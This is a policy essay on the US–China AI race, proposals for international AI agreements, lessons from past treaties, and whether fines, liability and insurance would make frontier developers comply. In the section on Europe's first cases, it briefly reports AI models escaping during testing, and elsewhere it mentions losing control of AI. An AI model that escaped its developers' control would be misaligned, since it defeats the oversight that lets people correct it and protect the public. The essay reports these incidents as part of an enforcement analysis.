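Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". That same year, OpenAI warned the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. If the American lead is four to eight months, as Lifland and colleagues estimate, a rule that delayed American developers by six months could eliminate most or all of it.

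In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up safety rules to stay ahead. The policy makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules seriously slow developers down, and being ahead without rules makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions.

The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which suggests that leads don't last. But a short lead is also easy to lose, and it could be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly. Much of the research Abiri draws on about the cost of rules concerns environmental regulation, where a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) found generally small effects on competitiveness. Environmental rules are a fair comparison for a duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, but a poor one for a waiting period or a research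 cap, which are meant to slow developers down.

Abiri's argument about security is stronger. A model that helps people attack computer networks or make pathogens endangers the country that built it, whether or not that country is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the United States could lose a race with China, that the race could start a war because each side feared a sudden shift in power, and that both could lose control of their AI. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke China into racing.

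A country can therefore adopt rules that barely slow its AI development on its own, without much risk to its position. For a rule that would cause months of delay, it needs either an agreement with its main rival or good reason to think the rival would not take advantage of the delay.

### Six designs

Proposals for international cooperation differ in how much they ask of a country and how much its rivals must be able to check.

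| Design | What a country accepts | What others must be able to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared principles | A public statement of aims | Nothing |
| Common standards tied to market access | Rules for its developers, and trade limits against countries without such rules | Whether each national regulator does its job |
| Inspection agency | Foreign inspectors in its data centres | Declared chips and their uses, and whether there are hidden ones |
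| Joint development | Building the most advanced AI only together with its rivals | That nobody is building it elsewhere |
| Halt to the most advanced training | No training runs above a fixed size | Nearly all large groups of chips, and some research |
| Deterrence by sabotage | No formal duty, but a risk of attack | How close a rival is to a decisive lead |

Countries agree most easily on shared principles. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. Britain hosted that meeting and is again the main supporter of this approach. The approach is weak because a country faces almost no consequences for breaking a principle. Countries may also refuse to sign, as the United States and Britain did with the declaration at the Paris summit in 2025.

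*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes trade restrictions as a stronger incentive. An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation regulators. Members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the goods depended on AI anywhere in their supply chain, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Inspectors would mostly check regulators, which is less intrusive than checking every data centre. But the proposal leaves out military AI, and shutting out an economy as large as China's or America's would also hurt the countries that did it.

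Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think the military exception is the main problem. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems are often identical, so inspecting either kind means looking into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Companies would have a reason to join if governments bought only from members. However, the cartel would do little about a civilian laboratory that loses control of a model.

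OpenAI's leaders called for an AI equivalent of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, in *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023). The agency they proposed could inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict deployment. It would need chip logs and access rights that are still mostly at the design stage. Even a good inspectorate depends on member states to act on its findings. The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

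Joint development does the most to reduce the reward for arriving first. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a single international laboratory with the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI. If all members shared the results, none would need to beat the others. In Gan's model, removing the prize has a large effect on risk. But each country would have to share its most valuable technology with its rivals, and whoever ran the laboratory would have enormous power. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. It offered to give up its bombs once controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first, and the plan failed.

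Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute support a halt and have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American coverage threshold, and require owners of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. This wide margin allows for better algorithms that reduce the computing needed for training, but it would bring many universities and small companies under inspection. The treaty would also restrict some research, which is much harder to police than chips.

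Deterrence does not require a formal agreement. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that tried to dominate through AI would face sabotage by its rivals. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". A rival could begin with spying and covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. The threat of sabotage should discourage states from trying to pull far ahead.

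This works only if states judge one another's progress correctly. Suppose a country expects to lose 100 units if its rival gains a decisive lead, and 20 units from the conflict that would follow a successful attack. It will expect to gain by attacking whenever it puts the chance of such a lead above 20%, even if the true chance is zero. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI rather than on what it can do. He also points out that a victim may not know who carried out a cyberattack or sabotage, which makes threats of retaliation less convincing.

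Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could be safer, because it would shorten the period in which states misjudge each other. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps's argument may hold for the risk of war, but a faster race also leaves less time for safety research.

### Washington, Beijing and London in late 2026

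President Trump has rejected joint restraint but accepted some contact with China. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created.

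Trump ruled out going much further as soon as the summit ended. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also compared warnings about AI to a hoax. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety when he announced the White House Accord.

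His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader agenda for the talks due in November, covering how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026), and a warning is much less useful if nobody has decided who must respond to it.

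On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle AI, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation instead. The difference matters because opposition to "robust" regulation would also apply to strict American laws. Under either wording, he leaves little room for an international regulator.

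At the same meeting, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He also urged wider use of AI in industry. Asia Times (2026) reports that China has been building its own group of partners and made AI agreements with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a July conference in Shanghai. These statements and partnerships don't show that China would accept inspectors or a limit on its own developers.

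In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' access through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Like the American chip rules, the controls could serve either competition or safety, and a government could later use them to enforce an agreement against other countries.

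Britain hopes to bring the two sides together when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Its proposed "Manchester Compact" has four aims, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
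- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The British government's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before December's G20 summit in Miami. Britain is putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids burdening British companies alone, but it means asking other governments for commitments that Britain has not yet put into a dedicated law. The United States planned to urge G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). An agreement that relies on existing national institutes would fit that position better than one that creates a new agency.

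In 2024 the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain, launched a network of government institutes that test AI models. Its members run joint tests to find out why laboratories in different countries get different results from the same model. An agreement on dangerous capabilities would need shared tests of this kind. But China does not belong to the network, and membership gives an institute no power over developers.

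Kreps told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. Countries have made agreements under similar conditions before, with very different results.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or possessing biological weapons but set up no inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

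Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories that secretly worked on weapons. The whole weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

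Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and Alibek changed his mind after visiting its former sites in 1991. Without inspections, a country that kept its promise had no good way to prove it, so it could not give others the assurance that makes restraint worthwhile.

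### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their weapons and the plants that make certain chemicals. Inspectors from the convention's own organisation watch the weapons being destroyed and visit chemical plants. To protect trade secrets, a plant can cover equipment or otherwise limit what inspectors see, as long as it offers another way to show it is following the rules. AI developers would want similar protection.

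Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and the United States destroyed its last in 2023. Inspections are only part of the reason. Many armed forces already doubted that the weapons were worth keeping, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of theirs.

The system is weaker against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, yet none ever has. The inspected country may also delay access for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive, which would be more than enough time to wipe the chips in a data centre.

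### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning large new fleets that they could hardly afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit their total tonnage. The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

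The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took about three years to build in a shipyard that foreign observers could watch, so rivals would probably have had time to respond if a country broke the limits. The limits held for over a decade and saved a great deal of money.

But the treaty restricted each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns without limiting the number of cruisers, and the navies began competing to build cruisers close to that size. Japan also designed an aircraft carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to stay below 10,000 tons, because smaller carriers did not count towards its carrier limit. The London treaty of 1930 counted these smaller carriers too and limited the cruisers of the three largest navies. In 1934 Japan, which wanted equality with the United States and Britain, gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

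A cap on training compute could divert competition in the same way, into algorithms, longer reasoning or training runs just below the threshold. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI is also harder to count than planes and missiles, and warn that two states may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

### Substitutes and trade restrictions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Members first agreed to halve their use of CFCs and later to end it. They could no longer buy CFCs from countries outside the agreement. Later they also stopped selling CFCs to those countries and restricted imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would therefore lose customers and suppliers.

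Cutting CFCs was also fairly cheap. DuPont, the largest producer, was developing substitutes and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Because the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had joined, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

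Every UN member state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Its trade restrictions probably helped, but from 1990 members also paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Enforcement also had an unusual advantage because banned emissions can be detected in the atmosphere. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since 2012. Another team traced about half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

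The protocol's history suggests that the plan of Trager and colleagues may be hard to enforce. The protocol's members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A customs officer would find it at least as hard to tell whether an uncertified AI system had helped design a car.

### Why members stay in

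No world government can force countries to keep a treaty, so a treaty holds only if each member prefers staying in to leaving. The economist Scott Barrett calls such an agreement self-enforcing. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that such agreements can attract many members only when cooperation brings little extra benefit.

A simple version of his argument has 100 identical countries. When one country shows restraint, it loses c units and every country, including itself, gains b units. If b is less than c, no country acts alone. A group of k members gains from acting together once kb is at least c, and the smallest such group is stable. If one member left, the others would no longer gain from restraint and would stop, so the leaver would lose too. In any larger group, a member can leave and still benefit from the restraint of the rest.

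With c = 10, two values of b give these results:

| Benefit to each country from one country's restraint | Members of the stable agreement | Gain per member | Gain per country if all 100 took part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 390 |
| 0.11 | 91 | 0.01 | 1 |

Only three countries join in the case where cooperation could achieve the most. The other 97 each gain 12 units without contributing anything, so they have no reason to join.

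Trade restrictions can change this, as Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Suppose b is 4 and trade with each other country is worth 0.2 units. If members trade only with members, a country that joins loses a net 6 units through its restraint, gains trade with the k existing members and loses trade with the 99 − k outsiders. Joining makes it better off if 0.2k − 0.2(99 − k) > 6, so at least 65 others must already be in. After that, all the remaining countries want to join and no member wants to leave. The Montreal Protocol helped countries get past the stage when too few had joined by taking effect only after countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it.

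Trade restrictions must also be worth imposing, since they hurt the members' own trade. Members of the Montreal Protocol had a reason to impose them, because otherwise CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable penalty, and its members could not tell who was violating it.

### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

A limit on the pace of AI development resembles each of the four treaties in some ways but differs from all of them in what members would give up.

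| Agreement | Can others see cheating? | What do members give up? | What do outsiders lose? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol | Mostly, from trade records and air samples | Chemicals with affordable substitutes | Trade in CFCs and some products |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Hardly | Weapons that the United States had already renounced | Nothing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | At declared sites | Weapons of doubtful military value | Trade in some chemicals |
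| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes, for battleships | Expensive ships, while keeping other classes | Nothing, but all the main navies had joined |
| Pace limit on AI | Large data centres, but not better algorithms | Possibly a decisive lead | Advanced chips, if the suppliers cooperate |

It helps that few countries lead in AI. Suppose only the United States and China can build the most advanced AI, and that a country loses 10 units by holding back but gives both itself and the other country 6. If both hold back, each gains 2. If one openly left the agreement, the other would stop holding back too and both would return to zero, so the agreement is self-enforcing. However, a country that cheats secretly gains 6 until the other finds out. As better algorithms make training cheaper, more countries could build such systems, and an agreement between two would no longer be enough.

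Restrictions on advanced chips could work somewhat like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few others could deny these chips to any country that stayed out of an agreement. This would work best against countries without their own chip industry. The threat is weaker against China because the United States already withholds many of its best chips. The United States could instead offer to sell China more of them in return for inspections, though China might then use the chips to catch up and leave the agreement.

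The most capable AI has no close substitute. Existing models and specialised systems for science or medicine could provide some of its benefits, but not the military or commercial advantage of being ahead. A government that expects a decisive advantage therefore gives up far more by agreeing to limits than a country did by replacing its CFCs.

Governments also disagree about the danger, and in an assurance game both sides must believe that a race is worse than mutual restraint. The American estimates for CFCs made the Montreal Protocol attractive to the United States even before anyone else joined. No government has a comparable estimate for AI, and Trump has dismissed fears that Xi and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, share, at least publicly.

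Countries can still agree where cheating brings little benefit. In November 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They created no way to verify compliance, but neither country has much to gain from letting AI start a nuclear war. Countries can also agree on incident warnings and common test methods, because each can benefit from them even if it keeps competing. These measures would not slow a race, but they could help both governments reach a shared view of the danger.

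Countries that agree to limit the pace of AI development also need time to respond if one of them breaks the limit. A frontier training run can finish in 90 days, far less time than a battleship took to build. An agreement that capped the number of chips in any one cluster could stretch the same run to a year. This would give inspectors longer to notice it, provided that neither side could quickly link several clusters or hide another one.

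## Would the penalties be enough to make developers comply?

Disclosure duties, pace limits and inspections slow a race only if developers obey them. Some will obey because they agree with the rule or dislike breaking the law. A developer that weighs only money will obey when

p × F > G

where G is what it gains by breaking the rule, F is the penalty and p is the chance that it has to pay. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Someone must notice the breach, an official must decide to sue, and the official must win. If each step succeeds half the time, p is only 12.5%.

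### The maximum fines

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Who can bring the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a repeat | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as New York | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, transparency and assessment duties | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately | US attorney general, or state attorneys general who opt in |
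| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation, with each day counting separately | US attorney general |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The state figures come from *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper. Courts have not yet settled how to count violations under the state laws, so a developer that skips the same promised test on ten models might have committed one violation or ten.

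The maximum European penalty rises with a company's turnover, not its spending. A research company that spent $12 billion and sold nothing would therefore face at most €15 million.

### Releasing a model six weeks early

A hypothetical developer with Anthropic's finances promises six more weeks of testing in its safety framework, then releases its model without them. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47% from the second, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, revenue grows by about 19% every six weeks, so we assume that releasing early raises the developer's revenue by 20% for six weeks. Six weeks of revenue is about $7.8 billion, and 20% of that is $1.6 billion. At Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15%, the developer would gain about $233 million.

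Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, one continuing violation would cost at most $42 million over 42 days. The European maximum is three percent of revenue, or about $1 billion based on Anthropic's nine-month revenue of $33.3 billion. That total includes $16.3 billion from the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The full-year figure will be higher.

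| | Maximum fine | Expected cost if p is 10% | Expected cost if p is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, one continuing violation | $42 million | $4.2 million | $21 million |
| EU AI Act | $1 billion | $100 million | $500 million |

Only the European maximum fine, at a 50% chance of having to pay it, outweighs the $233 million gain from releasing early. The American fine would not deter this developer even if it were certain. The early release earns $5.5 million a day and costs $1 million a day in fines, so the developer has no financial reason to stop even after being caught. Prosecutors could charge several violations at once, but at a 50% chance of payment they would need twelve for the expected fines to exceed the daily earnings.

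The gain is the least reliable figure here. It could be higher, because extra sales may earn much more than the average margin and customers who arrive early may stay. At a 50% margin, the gain would be $776 million, more than even the European fine. Winning the race could be worth far more. If the prize were $1 trillion, a six-week head start in Gan's main case would be worth about $23 billion, far more than any fine in the table.

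Rapid growth also weakens the European fine. The AI Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the "preceding financial year", which in EU competition cases means the year before the decision. If the same reading applies, a decision in December 2026 would use revenue from 2025. Anthropic had revenue of $2.6 billion in the first nine months of that year. If its fourth-quarter revenue was between that of the quarters before and after, the maximum fine would be roughly $120 million to $220 million. If the Commission waited until January 2027, it could use 2026 revenue instead, which could raise the maximum to well over $1 billion.

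### Consequences other than a fine

The FRONTIER Act lets attorneys general ask for an injunction, a court order to stop, as well as a fine. A fine charges the developer for releasing early, while an injunction cuts off further gains from doing so. If a court halted the early release after a week, the developer would keep $39 million instead of $233 million, so how quickly a judge acts could matter more than the size of the fine.

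Losing a market can also cost more than a fine. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU, and American export controls led Anthropic to shut off its two best models for everyone in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Department of War said that same month it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The department had clashed with Anthropic over military use and was not punishing it for carelessness. Developers cannot treat such losses as a reason to be careful if political disputes can also cause them.

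Customers might leave on their own. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Whether customers punish a company seems to depend on who suffers. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) estimated that when companies misled investors, the damage to their reputations cost them over 7.5 times as much as the legal penalties. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that violators' market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties, which leaves little sign of any further loss. An AI accident that mainly harms people who have no dealings with the developer looks more like an environmental violation.

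Personal liability would penalize the people who make the decisions. An executive who owns shares may profit from an early release while the company pays the fine. Under the FRONTIER Act, individuals could be imprisoned for up to ten years, but only if they wilfully violate an emergency order or cause someone else to. An executive who knowingly skipped a promised test would face no comparable penalty.

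### Who would bring the case?

The dispute over preemption is partly about who may sue. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

Supporters of a single national standard argue that developers should not have to follow fifty sets of rules, and that one federal agency can gather scarce experts in one place. Opponents fear that a federal government friendly to the industry would enforce little. Having more enforcers raises the chance that one of them brings a case. If three attorneys general each had an independent 20% chance of catching a breach, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 49%. They would often rely on the same evidence, however, so the actual advantage is smaller.

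Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, but would let them keep their general laws and their rules protecting children. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the federal duties, but a federal suit over the same violations would put their suits on hold. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore pause the states' suits by bringing its own, then settle for a small sum.

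The bill does not define "new", so a court might have to decide whether it would override SB 53, which is already in force. If it did, SB 53's duties would apparently end at once, but developers would have up to a year to publish a safety framework under the federal law.

Enforcement also takes staff. The bill's fees would cover only the cost of registering developers, and Congress would have to pay for the rest. In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, many of them working on research and industrial policy. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026.

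California has moved fastest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

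The suit also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Nuisance is a much older and more general legal claim than anything in SB 53, so the $1 million limit does not apply to it, and the FRONTIER Act would probably not affect it. Nuisance cases can also be very slow. A Californian county began one over lead paint in 2000, and three companies agreed to settle it for $305 million in 2019.

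### Europe's first cases

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the EU's AI Office documents about their incidents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office's first requests to developers concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

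*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing their replies.

Both cases depend on whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't, because it exempts research and testing before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans answer that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly support this view, because they treat a model's life as beginning with its first large training run, long before release. If the lawyers are right, a developer could take its greatest risks before release without fear of a European fine, whereas under the Commission's reading the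 exemption would offer little protection for a model that the company later sells.

The Commission also has to consider how the US might react. After the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law, Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the US administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. A tariff would hurt European exporters who have nothing to do with AI, which gives the Commission a reason to settle for a smaller fine or none. Researchers and civil-society groups have urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve", according to Tech Policy Press.

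### How data-protection fines worked out

The EU has tried large turnover-based fines before. Since May 2018 its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

The largest GDPR fine so far is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. It was about 1.1% of Meta's revenue in the previous year, or roughly 27% of the maximum fine. If the Commission imposed the same share of its own maximum in the early-release example, the fine would be about $270 million. With a 50% chance of having to pay it, the developer's expected cost would be $135 million, and the breach would be profitable again.

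Cases have also been slow. The privacy group noyb complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the law took effect, and Ireland announced its decision in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. Companies have appealed many of the largest fines, which postpones payment further.

Part of the delay came from giving most of the work to one country. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads the case, and many American technology companies chose Ireland. By January 2025, Ireland had imposed €3.5 billion of the €5.9 billion in fines across Europe, according to DLA Piper's annual survey. Other national regulators often thought Ireland was too lenient. In the Facebook part of noyb's case, Ireland proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million, and the others forced it up to €210 million. The AI Act avoids this bottleneck because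 the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, but this also allows American pressure to focus on one institution.

The fines did change behaviour, at least where companies expected scrutiny. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked over 27,000 websites and the outside technology companies they used, many of which collect visitors' data. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these companies for European visitors. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, but a drop persisted in advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most. The maximum fine had not changed, so the websites had most likely revised their estimate of p.

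### Liability after the harm

Victims of an accident can sue the developer for their losses, even if no regulator foresaw the danger. Because the developer owes more when the damage is greater, liability also encourages precautions that no law lists. But *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's legislators gave up liability provisions to pass SB 53. Victims must therefore rely on ordinary law, and they generally have to prove that the developer's product or conduct caused their loss. This may be hard when a criminal used the model or several models contributed.

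A company also cannot pay more than it has, a limit Steven Shavell analyzed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a $300 million precaution would lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The precaution would save the public $1 billion in expected harm. A company that could pay at most $150 billion would save only $150 million in expected damages, less than the precaution would cost, so it would skip it. Anthropic had about $150 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit in September.

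But shareholders would also lose their shares. If they could lose a company worth $1.5 trillion, the precaution would be worth about $1.5 billion to them. Liability should therefore restrain a highly valued leading developer much better than a small one with little to lose. Even a leading developer could not pay for the damage in the worst cases. Cutler and Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion.

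The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a chatbot company once valued at over $1 billion, shows how little money may be left for victims when a developer fails. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users before it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, Futurism reported that month. In early December it announced a winning bid of just over $32 million for its platform. Forty-two attorneys general had opposed the original plan to sell the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Selling the chats could have raised money for creditors, including victims, but it might have harmed the users whose chats were sold.

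### Making developers insure themselves

A government can require companies to set money aside or buy insurance before an accident. Texas began requiring this of oil and gas producers in 2001, after some had gone bankrupt and left polluting wells behind. Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that small producers' environmental record improved substantially and that much of their output moved to larger companies with better records. The same shift in AI would strengthen the leading developers.

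Insurers can also make their customers safer. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% when one state stopped paying for clean-ups from a public fund and owners had to buy private insurance. Leaks fell because insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak.

Insurers can learn which fuel tanks are dangerous because leaks are common, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. One flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims on the same day. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

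American nuclear operators solve part of this problem by sharing the cost of accidents. Each reactor site has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all reactors must contribute, which raises the total to about $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. Frontier developers could form a similar pool, but there are few of them, so each would owe a large share. The nuclear law also limits the industry's total liability and leaves Congress to decide what happens above the limit, so the public still bears the risk of the largest accidents.

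In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. When a model causes modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts would add damages for the larger risk, while the developer still had money to pay them. But the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. A hack that did $1 million of damage would therefore normally lead to less than $10 million in punitive damages, even if it had nearly caused a catastrophe.
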